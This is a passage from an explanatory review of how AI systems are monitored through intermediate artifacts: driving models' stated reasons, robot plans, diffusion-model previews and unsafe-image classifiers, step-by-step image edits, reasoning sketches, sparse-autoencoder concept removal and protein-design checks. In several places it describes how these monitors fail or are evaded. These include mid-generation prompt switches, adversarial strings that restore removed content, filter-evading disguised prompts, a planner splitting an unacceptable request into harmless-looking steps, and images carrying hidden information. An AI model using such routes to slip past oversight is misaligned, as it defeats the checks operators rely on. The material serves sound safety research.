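With Opus 5.5 as the judge, adding lane positions cut mistaken alarms from 15 to 4 and raised correct ones from 18 to 21. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, did better with lane positions than Opus 5.5 did without them. Some of the gain may come from the judge's instructions and examples, which the researchers also adapted to the new evidence.

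The remaining errors often involve other road users. The car's own motion isn't enough to check "keep distance to the lead vehicle", because the gap also depends on the other vehicle's motion. Judges could also be too literal. Qwen3.5-4B rejected one "stop" because the car was still moving at a few centimetres per second.

### How much danger the alarm would catch

The annotators separately marked 9 of the 100 paths as unsafe, and 7 of those 9 were inconsistent with the reason stated for them. The best monitor, which used Opus 5.5 and lane positions, flagged all 7 but also raised 18 false alarms among the 91 safe paths. Two simple monitors that did not use the text did worse. One that looks for unusual camera images flagged at most 3 unsafe paths, and one that checks whether another road user is within two seconds' reach flagged 4, with 33 false alarms.

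The monitor correctly detected 21 paths that departed from their stated reason, including the 7 unsafe paths. The other 14 were safe, and they account for most of the monitor's 18 false alarms. Only 4 false alarms resulted from misjudging consistency. For example, a plan that states a lane change but keeps the car in its lane is inconsistent but may be perfectly safe. Judging consistency better can't solve this problem, because even a perfect consistency monitor would have raised 19 false alarms here.

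False alarms matter much more on the road than in this benchmark, where 9% of the paths were unsafe. Suppose that 1 plan in 1,000 is unsafe and the monitor's error rates stay the same. It would then catch 7/9 of unsafe plans and raise an alarm on 18/91 of safe ones:

| | Plans | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 100 | 78 |
| Safe | 99,900 | 19,760 |
| Total | 100,000 | 19,838 |

Only 78 of the 19,838 alarms, or about 0.4%, would be real. A car that makes ten plans a second would average about two false alarms every second. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from about 20% to about 0.08%.

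These figures are only illustrative. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so ordinary driving might trigger fewer false alarms. The detection rate is also uncertain because the monitor caught seven of just nine unsafe paths, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 97%.

Stricter alarm rules make alarms more reliable but miss more inconsistencies. When only the lowest score triggered an alarm, Opus 5.5's alarms were correct 88% of the time but caught only 27% of the inconsistencies. A monitor can also wait for two consecutive alarms, since a car that replans may correct itself before it has followed much of a bad path. With Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, waiting raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of inconsistencies caught from 88% to 60%. Neither result shows how many unsafe paths would get through, because both concern inconsistency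 rather than danger.

An alarm with so many false positives could still be useful if responding to a false alarm does little harm. The system could save the plan for later review or run a second, more careful check. It shouldn't make the car brake hard, because sudden braking is dangerous. Yu, Feng and Elbaum tested only recorded plans, so it isn't known whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer.

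This check cannot detect an unsafe plan that matches its description. Two of the 9 unsafe paths matched their descriptions, as did 5 of 15 in a separate set that the researchers picked from hazardous scenes. In these cases, the danger lay in how the car would carry out the manoeuvre. For example, a car might correctly state that it will move left around a parked van but plan to pass too close to it. Catching this requires comparing the path with the surroundings.

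The check is also unreliable when the description is wrong. Suppose a car generates text describing the road as clear and plans to accelerate while a pedestrian is crossing. The text and the path agree, so the monitor raises no alarm. The researchers avoided such cases by having people remove the unreliable reasons before the monitors were scored. Across all 150 pairs, 17 paths were unsafe, so 8 of them came with one of the 50 removed reasons. A car on the road would need an automatic way to screen its reasons before the check.

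### Repairing a reason as the model writes it

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed such a screen and also used it to correct the text. They call reasoning *correctable* if a monitor can detect that it is going wrong and improve it as the model writes, and *actionable* if correcting it changes the behaviour in the intended direction. In one driving example, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to accelerate because the light for going straight was green, although it was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. Replacing that reason with one that identified the yellow arrow made the planned path slow towards a stop, so the reasoning was actionable.

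Their method, called TRUST, uses a separate value model. At each point in the text, it estimates

V(o, r) = probability that the finished reason will be correct,

where o is the observation and r is the text so far. To train it, Karnik and colleagues sampled six reasons per scene and kept the scenes where the six contradicted each other. A vision-language model then judged which reasons were correct. Unlike a failure probe, TRUST doesn't read the driving model's activations, so an outside party with the images and the text could use it as a monitor.

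If V falls below a threshold, TRUST starts to steer the text. It takes the ten tokens that the driving model considers most likely to come next and changes the probability p(w) of each token w to a value proportional to

p(w) · exp{β(g(w) − ḡ)}.

Here g(w) is the value model's estimate of the log-odds that the finished reason will be correct if the text continues with w, and ḡ is the average of g over the ten tokens. The constant β sets the steering strength. Steering doesn't change the driving model, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities and control over what it writes next.

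Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next word has a 60% chance of being "accelerate" and a 10% chance of being "decelerate". The value model estimates that the finished reason will be correct 45% of the time after "accelerate" and 50% of the time after "decelerate", a difference of 0.2 in log-odds. With β = 15, the setting for driving, this difference multiplies the odds of "decelerate" over "accelerate" by about 20, making "decelerate" more than three times as likely as "accelerate". A small error in the value model's estimates can therefore lead to the wrong choice.

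On 730 new driving reasons, TRUST flagged 86.4% of the incorrect ones and 10.3% of the correct ones. Steering corrected 76.1% of the incorrect reasons and made 5.6% of the correct ones incorrect, raising the share of correct reasons from 75.9% to 90.0%. A vision-language model also judged these results, so TRUST may partly have learned that model's biases. When a different model judged a sample of 100 scenes, the share of correct reasons rose from 67.8% to 79.5%, a somewhat smaller gain.

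Karnik and colleagues then tested Alpamayo 1.5 in 888 simulated scenes. In a hard subset of 300, where the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path, the collision rate fell by 30.4%, from 15.33% (46 collisions) to 10.67% (32). Over all 888 scenes, it fell only from 16.22% to 15.32%, which could be due to chance. These rates imply that the benefit was confined to the hard subset, since collisions in the other 588 scenes rose slightly, from 98 to 104.

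It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from more accurate reasons. For comparison, the researchers generated four complete reasons per step and used the one that TRUST rated highest. This raised correctness to 85.9% but prevented no collisions in the hard subset. In that subset, steering more than doubled the number of statements about braking, from 2,701 to 6,066, and the car slowed more after them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from general caution. Inserting extra braking statements regardless of the scene would help separate the two explanations.

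The text influenced the driving in either case, because the researchers changed nothing else. This fits the simulated tests by Nguyen and colleagues, in which editing Alpamayo 1.5's text changed how fast it drove.

### Better claims, but the same robot behaviour

Karnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepThinkVLA, the robot-arm model that Trinh and colleagues had tested by replacing its plans. TRUST again improved the text. The share of correct claims about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct choices about what to do next rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. But the arm's success rate over 1,509 simulated episodes barely changed, from 78.86% to 78.26%. Steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

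The robot's gripper often didn't move as its text said it would. When the text called for grasping or releasing, the fingers moved that way during the next ten actions only 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise hardly moved. A lack of movement isn't always a contradiction, since the arm may need more than ten actions to reach an object. Opposite movement is harder to explain. When the text called for opening the gripper, it closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

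This seems to conflict with Trinh and colleagues' finding that DeepThinkVLA follows its plan closely enough for a correct plan to offset much of the damage from a wrong instruction. The table compares what each group changed. The ranges for Karnik and colleagues are 95% confidence intervals from 100 episodes.

| Change to the text | Study | Effect on success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Replace object names | Trinh and colleagues | −8.3 on average, −19.3 when only language sets the goal |
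| Shuffle the sentences | Trinh and colleagues | Within 4 |
| Reverse direction words | Trinh and colleagues | Within 4 |
| Replace half the tokens at random | Trinh and colleagues | Within 4 |
| Reverse claims about holding an object | Karnik and colleagues | +1 (−4 to +6) |
| Reverse the chosen action, such as grasp or release | Karnik and colleagues | +5 (0 to +10) |
| Change object identities | Karnik and colleagues | +1 (−5 to +7) |
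| Remove the text | Karnik and colleagues | +5 (0 to +10) |

The most plausible explanation is that DeepThinkVLA uses the plan mainly to decide which object to act on, and mostly ignores its claims about directions or the gripper. TRUST improved claims about the gripper and the next action, which hardly affect how the arm moves. It had little room to improve object identities, because 94.4% were already correct.

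Some recordings support this explanation. Trinh and colleagues inspected five episodes in which the task was to turn on a stove but the edited plan named a different object. In three, that object wasn't in the scene, and the arm turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the plan named cream cheese, which was on the table, and the arm moved toward it and failed the task. One of those two plans included an instruction to turn the cream cheese's knob. An object's name in the plan therefore seems to matter only when the object is in view, though five episodes of one task can't establish this.

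The two results for object names still don't fully match. The interval from Karnik and colleagues excludes the 8.3-point average loss that Trinh and colleagues measured, but not the smaller losses, of about 3 to 5 points, on tasks that the scene largely reveals. The groups used different versions of the benchmark and changed the names in different ways. Testing both kinds of name change on the same goal-dependent tasks would resolve the discrepancy.

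The object name in this arm's plan is worth checking before the arm moves. The plan's claims about the gripper are much less useful, and reading the gripper's commands directly would be better.

### Choosing the action that fits the plan

A monitor can also keep the plan and look for actions that carry it out. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with a robot arm whose model writes out its next subtask, such as picking up a can of soup. The system samples ten possible action sequences, predicts the final image each would produce, and has a vision-language model check those images against the subtask. The arm executes the first sequence that passes.

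The text doesn't need to influence the arm's actions, because even if the policy ignored its own plan, the system would reject most actions that didn't fit it. The plan does have to be right, because if it names the wrong can, the system will select an action that picks up that can. Wu and colleagues checked the written plans on familiar tasks, using a model trained only on those tasks. The plans were always correct, and most failures came from the actions.

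With the policy they trained on the most varied data, selection raised success in every setting in the table.

| Tasks | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 89% | 97% |
| New combinations of familiar skills | 38% | 53% |
| Familiar, with a new camera view and background | 25% | 45% |

The gains depend on at least one of the ten sequences being good. If each has a 20% chance of success and the ten are independent, at least one will succeed 89% of the time. With a 1% chance each, this falls to 10%. When Wu and colleagues trained the policy on only ten tasks, selection didn't help with new combinations (18% without it and 16% with it).

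The experiments also let the system predict outcomes nearly perfectly, by running ten copies of the simulator the arm worked in. When the judge approved a sequence, the researchers set all the copies to its final state and continued from there, so the arm never had to repeat the approved movement in a world that might respond differently. A real robot would have to use a less accurate predictor, so its gains would probably be smaller. The judge also made mistakes, especially about whether the gripper was touching an object.

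*Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) tested a related check on a real robot arm, using a learned world model (a network that predicts how a scene will change). A vision-language model proposes three plans, the world model predicts the result of each step, and a critic estimates whether the goal will hold at the end. If no plan passes, the vision-language model tries again. The arm succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts with this check and in 32 of 60 without it.

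Correcting wrong plans can account for at most 4 of the 18 extra successes, because without the check the plan was wrong in only 4 of the 60 attempts. The other gains came from fewer failed grasps and placements, even though both versions used the same movement skills. The check may have favoured plans that were easier to carry out, or the arm may have succeeded more often by chance.

A weak world model can also make the critic's approval uninformative. When Eze and Crick substituted an older model, the critic couldn't approve 38% of the plans within the allowed number of tries, and the arm carried them out anyway. Those plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the approved ones.

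The predictions in Verify2Act are also internal image features, so a person can't inspect them to see why the critic rejected a plan. *τ₀-VLA* (2026) instead searches over written subtasks and evaluates each by a predicted final image, which a person could also inspect. But a predictor can overestimate success. In robot experiments by Liu and colleagues, every generated video ended in success even though many attempts failed.

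## Can image generation be overseen through sketches and edits?

A picture has no effect until someone sees it, so the operator of an image generator can check the finished image before releasing it. Intermediate artifacts are still useful if they reveal a problem sooner or show which step caused it. Diffusion models produce a rough preview as a by-product, but it is least clear at the start, when stopping would save the most work. Systems that build a picture through separate edits give an overseer much more to examine, though the evidence for them is limited.

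### The preview inside a diffusion model

At every step, a diffusion network predicts the noise in the current picture. Removing all of that noise at once gives a prediction of the finished image. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, use this preview to look for sexual or violent content. The formula is

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − a) · e) / √a,

where xₜ is the current noisy picture, e is the predicted noise, and a is the share of signal variance left, which rises from near 0 to near 1 as the picture forms. Most generators work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, so a decoder must also turn the result into pixels.

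To see why early previews are poor, suppose someone takes a known image x₀ and adds noise ε to it, giving xₜ = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε. Putting this into the formula gives

x̂₀ − x₀ = √((1 − a)/a) · (ε − e).

The preview therefore multiplies any error in the predicted noise by √((1 − a)/a). This factor is about 10 when a is 0.01, 1.7 when a is 0.25, and 0.33 when a is 0.9. A small error that can ruin the preview early in generation hardly shows near the end.

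Even a perfect network would give blurry early previews. Training penalises the squared error, so the network's best prediction is an average over all the images that could lie under the noise. If a dog could still be on the left or the right, the preview shows a faint smear on both sides. During generation there is no original image under the noise, so the preview is a forecast of an image that later steps have yet to determine.

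Han and Lee compared previews with finished images using CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers, which are closer for images with similar content. In three versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, the similarity passed 0.90 with 15 of 50 steps left and 0.95 with 10 left. Previews are therefore most dependable in roughly the last third of the process. CLIP mainly captures the overall content of a scene, so a small but important detail, such as a knife in someone's hand, could still change during those final steps.

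### Detecting unwanted content before the picture is finished

Software can detect unwanted content earlier if its developers train it on noisy pictures. *FlowGuard* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) decodes the partly denoised latent without using the preview formula. A linear decoder produces a small picture, a filter smooths out the fine noise, and a classifier predicts whether the finished image will be unsafe.

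At step 20 of 50, FlowGuard's F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.90 on the five generators in its training data, and between 0.74 and 0.88 on four others. It missed about a third of the unsafe images from two of the unfamiliar generators. An ordinary classifier built for finished images labelled all of these noisy images unsafe. FlowGuard's average F1 score rose from about 0.75 at the earliest steps to 0.95 at the end.

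Much of this depends on training the classifier at many noise levels, from clear pictures to progressively noisier ones. A classifier trained at a fixed noise level peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 and fell to 0.67 by step 49, when the picture was almost clean. So a monitor that works at one stage of a draft may fail at another, even if the other stage is easier.

*Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies a classifier to the predicted noise e instead. People can't read this noise, so it is closer to an internal signal than to an artifact, although the preview formula turns it into a picture. The table shows results on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts that the classifier flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unwanted ones.

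| Step (of 50) | Accuracy | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.0% | 26.1% |
| 10 | 84.5% | 35.1% |
| 15 | 80.8% | 53.6% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 42.4% |
| 30 | 85.0% | 35.7% |
| 40 | 88.2% | 26.4% |
| 50 | 90.3% | 20.6% |

Accuracy is highest at step 5, even though a preview would show very little at that point. The most likely reason is that the classifier is recovering the prompt, which the network uses to predict the noise. The labels in this test also came from the prompts, not from anyone checking the finished images. The unwanted prompts were written for image generators, while the harmless ones were captions of ordinary photographs, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the two writing styles apart.

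Recovering the prompt can still be useful. The classifier was 93.9% accurate on a test that included prompts disguised to get past text filters, because a disguised prompt still has to steer the network towards the same content. But this result concerns what the user asked for, and it doesn't show that the classifier can predict content the prompt never mentioned.

An early check also relies on the picture not changing much afterwards. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) supports this for ordinary use, reporting that images largely keep the character of the original prompt even when the prompt changes in later steps. Han and Lee tested a deliberate attack that started with a harmless prompt, switched to a sexual one partway through, and slightly altered the latent to strengthen the effect. A single check before the switch would have found nothing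 wrong.

Their own system checks every few steps and weakens the unwanted content when its score rises. It was less effective against attacks launched 15 steps before the end, because few steps remained to correct the picture. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 without such an attack, it reduced the rate of inappropriate images from 41% to 21% for plain prompts and from 49% to 17% for disguised ones. An older method that applies a fixed correction without any monitoring reduced the rates to 23% and 20%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on monitoring.

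The finished image remains the best thing to check. People assigned FlowGuard's test labels by looking at finished images, so its early judgements are predictions of what a later check would find. Stopping early saves computation, but an operator who can wait for the finished image has little reason to rely on the preview alone.

### Building a picture one edit at a time

Chain-of-Image Generation replaces these blurry previews with a series of complete pictures. Kim and colleagues used two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the step-by-step instructions and the image model Nano Banana to carry them out. The first picture contains plain grey placeholders for the main subjects. Later edits fill in details, such as the colour of a bowl or what two people are doing, and the background comes last.

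This lets a monitor step in during generation. In one example, the layout had five trucks where the prompt asked for four. The monitor added an instruction to delete one, and the remaining edits continued from the corrected picture. In another, the image model failed to fill in the placeholder for some purple pine trees, and an extra edit fixed it. With an ordinary diffusion model, the operator would usually have to start again and hope for a better result.

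Kim and colleagues measured two properties, one of which was *readability*, or whether a viewer can tell what each step did. To measure it, they used a multimodal model, which accepts both text and images, to check for the requested attribute before and after the relevant edit.

| Attribute | Score before its step | Score after its step |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 13.12 | 88.71 |
| Shape | 59.70 | 81.13 |
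| Texture | 8.65 | 74.68 |

The requested colour or texture is nearly always absent before its step and usually present afterwards, so an overseer can trace most of these changes to an instruction. The requested shape is more often present beforehand because the placeholder already has roughly the right outline.

The scores don't measure whether anything else changed in the same step. An edit that turned a cup green and also removed a warning sign from the wall would get full marks for the cup. An overseer would also need to check for changes outside the intended area, which software could do by comparing the pictures from before and after the edit.

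*Causal relevance* is whether a step affects the final image. To test it, Kim and colleagues changed a colour in one instruction, for example making a red bowl blue, and looked for the new colour. The new colour scored 1.35 without the change. With the change, it scored 85.32 right after the edit and 89.52 in the final image.

Some effect from the instruction was to be expected, since the image model receives only the current picture and the next instruction. It is more informative that the change lasted, because an editing model produces a whole new picture each time and any later step could have undone it. The test covered only colours and left out changes to grey because the placeholders are grey. A person's position or expression may be harder to preserve through later edits than the colour of a bowl.

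The overseer also can't see how the image model carries out each edit. If the model always draws a woman when told to add a nurse, the overseer can see at which step this happens but not why. The plan doesn't explain it, because a separate language model wrote the plan without knowing how the image model would respond. The plan is reliable evidence only of what the image model was told to do.

Because of that separation, the image model can't adjust the plan to make its own work look better, as a driving model can when it writes its own reasons. However, the planner might leave out part of the prompt, or split an unacceptable request into steps that each look harmless. A monitor therefore has to read the plan as a whole and compare it with the original prompt. Pictures can also carry information that people can't see, as CycleGAN's street maps did, so an overseer who looks at every picture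 may still miss something the next edit will use.

Building pictures this way had mixed effects on quality. The table compares it with Nano Banana generating each picture in one pass. All scores are percentages, and a multimodal model again scored the pictures on the three standard benchmarks.

| Test | One pass | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 89.91 | 94.84 |
| GenEval, counting | 92.50 | 86.25 |
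| T2I-CompBench, overall | 84.20 | 85.08 |
| ConceptMix, overall | 86.43 | 82.86 |
| ConceptMix, most complex prompts | 84.11 | 78.49 |
| Similar people with different features | 71.7 | 77.8 |

The last test uses 300 prompts that Kim and colleagues designed to provoke a common failure, in which a generator merges similar people or mixes up their features. For example, it may draw three firefighters when asked for four with different accessories. Separate placeholders help prevent this. The step-by-step method drew the right number of people for 87.7% of prompts, compared with 72.4% when the image was generated in one pass.

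On ConceptMix, the method fell further behind as prompts became more complex. Kim and colleagues attribute this to crowded scenes, where placeholders become ambiguous and one object's attributes leak into another. So the method does worst on complex images, where a readable history would be most useful.

Other systems, such as the one in *Think in Strokes, Not Pixels*, use one model to both draft and check the image. That model may carry hidden state from one draft to the next, so information could reach the final image without passing through the visible draft. The colour test would be more informative for these systems, because nothing in their design ensures that the final image follows the draft.

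### Do models use the sketches they reason with?

Some multimodal models also use pictures to answer questions, for example by zooming in on part of an image, drawing a line through a geometry diagram, or marking the objects they are counting. *Latent Sketchpad* (2025) has the model itself generate visual content as it reasons, and presents this as a way to inspect the model's visual thinking. As with robots and pictured subgoals, a sketch is informative about the answer only if the model uses the sketch to reach it.

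In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested two models that zoom in on parts of a photograph while they reason. When they replaced each close-up with one from the wrong part of the photograph and left the reasoning text alone, accuracy hardly changed and sometimes rose slightly. Accuracy changed much more when they put mistakes into the text and left the close-ups alone.

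Liu and colleagues attribute this result to the training, which rewarded the models for including close-ups even when the close-ups showed the wrong thing. There are two other reasons to expect this result. The models could still see the whole photograph, so a close-up gave them more detail but no new source of information. Also, a mistake in the text can state a wrong conclusion, while a close-up of the wrong area is just unhelpful.

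*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used more misleading pictures. Its 1,200 problems range from geometry to household scenes and exclude any that a model could solve from a written caption alone. The model specifies a drawing, such as a line between two points, and a separate program draws it on the image. The study compared four conditions, in which the model reasoned in text, specified drawings without seeing them, saw the drawings, or saw plausible but wrong ones.

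| Model | Text only | Drawings requested but not shown | Drawings shown | Wrong drawings shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

Compared with text alone, seeing the drawings lowered accuracy for three of the four models and left o3's almost unchanged. Wrong drawings still changed between 32.7% and 54.2% of the answers, depending on the model, even though overall accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points. Many of these changes must have been corrections that offset new errors, or one wrong answer replacing another. Some may also be ordinary variation, since a model can answer the same question differently on two runs.

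The effect was largest for questions about objects in three-dimensional scenes, where wrong drawings lowered accuracy by about 14 points on average. This is a much larger effect than Liu and colleagues found, probably because a misleading drawing contradicts the original image, while a close-up of the wrong area doesn't. Alpamayo 1.5 likewise reacted to a false sentence but hardly to a missing one.

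The drawings were often bad. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, scored the models' requests 0.96 to 0.99 out of 1 for relevance, but scored the resulting drawings only 0.59 to 0.63 for matching those requests. On geometry problems, GPT-5.5 scored 81% with text alone, 46% with the drawings it had asked for, and 55% with deliberately wrong ones. Here the drawing program's ordinary mistakes seem to have done at least as much harm as the deliberate ones.

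An overseer should therefore compare each sketch with the request that produced it. A mismatch is a useful warning, especially in spatial tasks, because the model may well act on the faulty sketch. A correct sketch is less reassuring, since the model may have based its answer on the original image instead.

Developers can train models to depend more on their sketches. Liu and colleagues reward a close-up when another model can answer the question from it alone, and prefer close-ups with little irrelevant content. This makes the close-up better evidence for the answer, but a model could still choose a good one and then ignore it. Yan and colleagues describe a more direct approach, View Dropout, which limits how much information can flow straight from the original views to the answer, so that the model has to rely on the images it generates.

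### Finding and removing concepts inside the network

Researchers have also tried to oversee image generators through their activations. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Stable Diffusion at all 50 denoising steps. The activations form a 16 by 16 grid over the picture, so an overseer can display where each feature is active as a heat map.

The features are fairly easy to interpret. About two per object were enough to identify it accurately in most steps. Features for butterflies responded only where there was a butterfly, whatever the style of the picture, and features for a brick style responded to the brick pattern but not to the object in front of it. An overseer can use these features to see where the network represents a concept, which a written plan can't show.

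The same features can be used to remove a concept. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) outlines a procedure that encodes the activations, multiplies the features linked to the unwanted concept by a negative number, and decodes the result back into the network. Cywiński and Deja tested this on a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects, using a classifier to check what remained.

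| What they removed | Pictures where the classifier no longer recognised it | Other concepts of the same kind still recognised | Concepts of the other kind still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A style | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| An object | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

Removing a style worked very well. Removing an object worked less often and also damaged the style of many pictures.

These scores have a weakness, because a classifier may also fail to recognise a horse when the whole picture is ruined. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*. After SAeUron removed an object, 57% of the pictures had visible defects such as grey blotches, compared with 2% without any attempted removal. Three similar methods produced defects in 43% to 61% of pictures.

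This seems to happen because the negative multipliers push activations far outside their normal range, so the later layers receive values unlike any they were trained on. With SAeUron at a typical setting, 51.3% of the altered activations had an overall size outside the usual distribution. Cassano and colleagues therefore used the features only to locate the object, then overwrote those parts of the grid with activations from elsewhere in the same picture. This cut the defect rate from 57% to 16.3% and removed the object almost as often, so the features were accurate enough to locate the object even though multiplying them was a poor way to remove it.

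Neither approach held up well against an attacker. Cassano and colleagues added short strings to the prompts, optimised to bring removed objects back. SAeUron's removal rate fell from 83.7% to 34.2%, and that of their own replacement method fell from 84.6% to 28.3%. Cywiński and Deja had used the same kind of attack with the same settings and reported only a minimal drop. It is unclear why the results differ so much, but the later figures make it risky to rely on SAeUron to block harmful content.

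Cassano and colleagues also found that an automatic judge can correctly identify which methods are worse but greatly underestimate how often they fail. On a set of 150 images, most human reviewers saw defects in 90.7% of the pictures from one removal method, while a multimodal model reported them in only 39.5%. Kim and colleagues' scores for step-by-step generation also come from a multimodal model. The jump from 13 to 89 for colour is too large for such errors to explain easily, but differences of a few points between benchmarks could be less reliable.

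Early noise is a problem for activations too. In Cassano and colleagues' maps, the detected areas were scattered at first and tightened around the object only as the picture became clearer. SAeUron's feature-based recognition also improved as denoising went on. Sparse autoencoders also work best for concepts in their training data, and SAeUron was less successful at removing content that its autoencoder hadn't been trained on.

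Reading these features requires access to the model's activations, but anyone who can use a commercial generator can ask it to make an image one edit at a time, as Kim and colleagues did with Nano Banana.

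## What do protein and molecule drafts show an overseer?

A person can count the trucks in a picture but can't tell by looking at a protein's backbone whether the protein will bind to a virus. Biologists therefore use other models to judge protein drafts, and laboratory tests to check whether those models were right.

### Checking a backbone by refolding

The pipeline of RFdiffusion, ProteinMPNN and AlphaFold2 ends with a refolding check, which compares AlphaFold2's prediction with the original backbone. The usual measure is the root-mean-square deviation,

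RMSD = √( (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖² ),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the positions of amino acid i in the backbone and in the prediction, and N is the number of amino acids. If the deviation is small, the sequence probably folds into the shape in the draft.

*Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) still uses this check, with the predictor ESMFold, and counts a backbone as "designable" if the best of its eight sequences is predicted to fold to within 2 ångströms of it. A backbone can therefore pass even if most of its sequences fail. If each sequence had an independent one-in-four chance of passing, about 90% of backbones would pass.

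The average can also mislead. Suppose 95 of 100 amino acids match exactly, but the five that carry out the protein's chemistry are each 8 ångströms out of place. The RMSD is about 1.8 ångströms, so the design passes. If the only error is instead in a floppy tail of ten amino acids, each 10 ångströms out of place, the RMSD is about 3.2 ångströms and a good design fails.

Watson and colleagues set a separate 1-ångström limit for functional sites, which catches the first error. Korbeld and colleagues found the second error in practice. Full-length predicted structures of natural proteins passed less often than experimental structures, which tend to lack flexible ends. Cutting off the ends, or leaving the worst-fitting parts out of the comparison, removed the difference.

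### A bottleneck that developers have kept

The backbone is normally a true bottleneck, and it is unlikely to carry hidden information like that in CycleGAN's street maps. Developers trained RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN separately, so training never rewarded a private code between them. ProteinMPNN's training also added 0.2 ångströms of noise to the coordinates, which would have blurred any finer pattern.

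Designers sometimes give the model that chooses a protein's amino acids information that isn't in the backbone. *Generative machine learning for protein design* (Wanasekara, Wagle and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 methods, including LigandMPNN, a relative of ProteinMPNN that also receives the positions of nearby atoms outside the protein, such as those of a drug or a metal. Designers can also fix some amino acids in advance, so the backbone doesn't determine them.

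The readable handover to a separate sequence model remained in use with RFdiffusion's successor because it improved the results. In *De novo Design of All-atom Biomolecular Interactions with RFdiffusion3*, Butcher, Krishna and colleagues (2025) describe a model that generates every atom, including the side groups. Its output already contains a sequence, which could have made the separate draft unnecessary. But the sequence matched the structure better when ProteinMPNN rewrote it, so they used a separate sequence model in all their later tests. They attribute the better match to the fact that RFdiffusion3 has the final backbone only in its last step.

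### Shape is not function

An overseer may not know what a protein does even if its backbone faithfully determines the sequence, because function depends on the side groups, how the protein moves and what it interacts with in a cell. The draft is most informative when biologists already know the functional site. *Static Recovery Is Not Dynamic Stability* (2026) describes how RFdiffusion can hold the coordinates of such a site fixed at every step and build only the surrounding scaffold. The overseer then knows that the site has the right geometry in the draft, but not whether it will keep that geometry as the protein moves.

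In Butcher and colleagues' tests of RFdiffusion3, at least one of eight sequences refolded within 1.5 ångströms for 98% of the backbones generated without any functional requirement. Designs that had to perform a function succeeded less often. Of 190 enzymes designed to split a particular chemical bond, 35 did so repeatedly, and one of five designs for binding DNA worked. These were different proteins with much harder jobs, so the figures don't give an error rate for the refolding check, but they show that a good fold is only a first requirement.

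The check can also approve a sequence that probably wouldn't fold at all. Korbeld and colleagues took 50 small natural proteins and randomly replaced between 10% and 60% of their amino acids, which normally ruins a protein. When AlphaFold2 also received the sequences of related natural proteins, more than 60% of the variants with 30% of their amino acids replaced still passed at a lenient confidence threshold. Without the related sequences, almost none passed once 20% had been replaced. However, about a fifth passed at that level of replacement when the group started from ProteinMPNN's sequences, the kind protein designers usually have, instead of natural ones.

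There is also no agreed standard for passing. Korbeld and colleagues analysed 493 designs that laboratories had already tested and found that the RMSD limit that best separated successes from failures ranged from 1 to 4 ångströms, depending on the dataset. *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* compared three automatic scores with laboratory results. According to Wanasekara and colleagues, it found that the scores were only moderately able to tell good designs from bad ones.

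A moderately accurate filter is still very useful when most candidates fail. Watson and colleagues used AlphaFold2 to choose 95 designs for each of five target proteins, and 19% of the designs bound to their targets. For four of the targets, the success rate was about a hundred times that of earlier campaigns. They attribute a factor of about ten to RFdiffusion and another ten to AlphaFold2's filtering. Checking these intermediate results can therefore make a batch of designs much better, though it can't guarantee that any one design will work.

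A protein design can fail even if its draft, the backbone, was good. *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* describes attempts to rescue failed designs by keeping their backbones and replacing their sequences. An overseer would need to do something similar to find out whether a laboratory failure came from the backbone stage or the sequence stage.

### When one model writes both sequence and structure

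*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ESM3, a model that represents a protein's sequence, structure and function as parallel rows of tokens. It was trained to fill in hidden tokens. According to Biohub's *ESM3*, this lets it generate any of the three from a partial description of the others. People can't read the structure tokens directly, but a decoder turns them into atomic coordinates. When known structures were encoded and then decoded, the error was under 0.3 ångströms.

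Hayes and colleagues used these tokens as drafts when they designed a new fluorescent protein, in a procedure they call a chain of thought. They gave ESM3 a few amino acids and part of the structure needed to produce the glow. The model first generated structure tokens for a whole backbone, and software discarded backbones that distorted the active site or resembled the natural protein too closely. ESM3 then generated a sequence for each remaining backbone. The procedure then alternated between revising the sequence and the structure, rejecting any candidate whose active site lost its shape.

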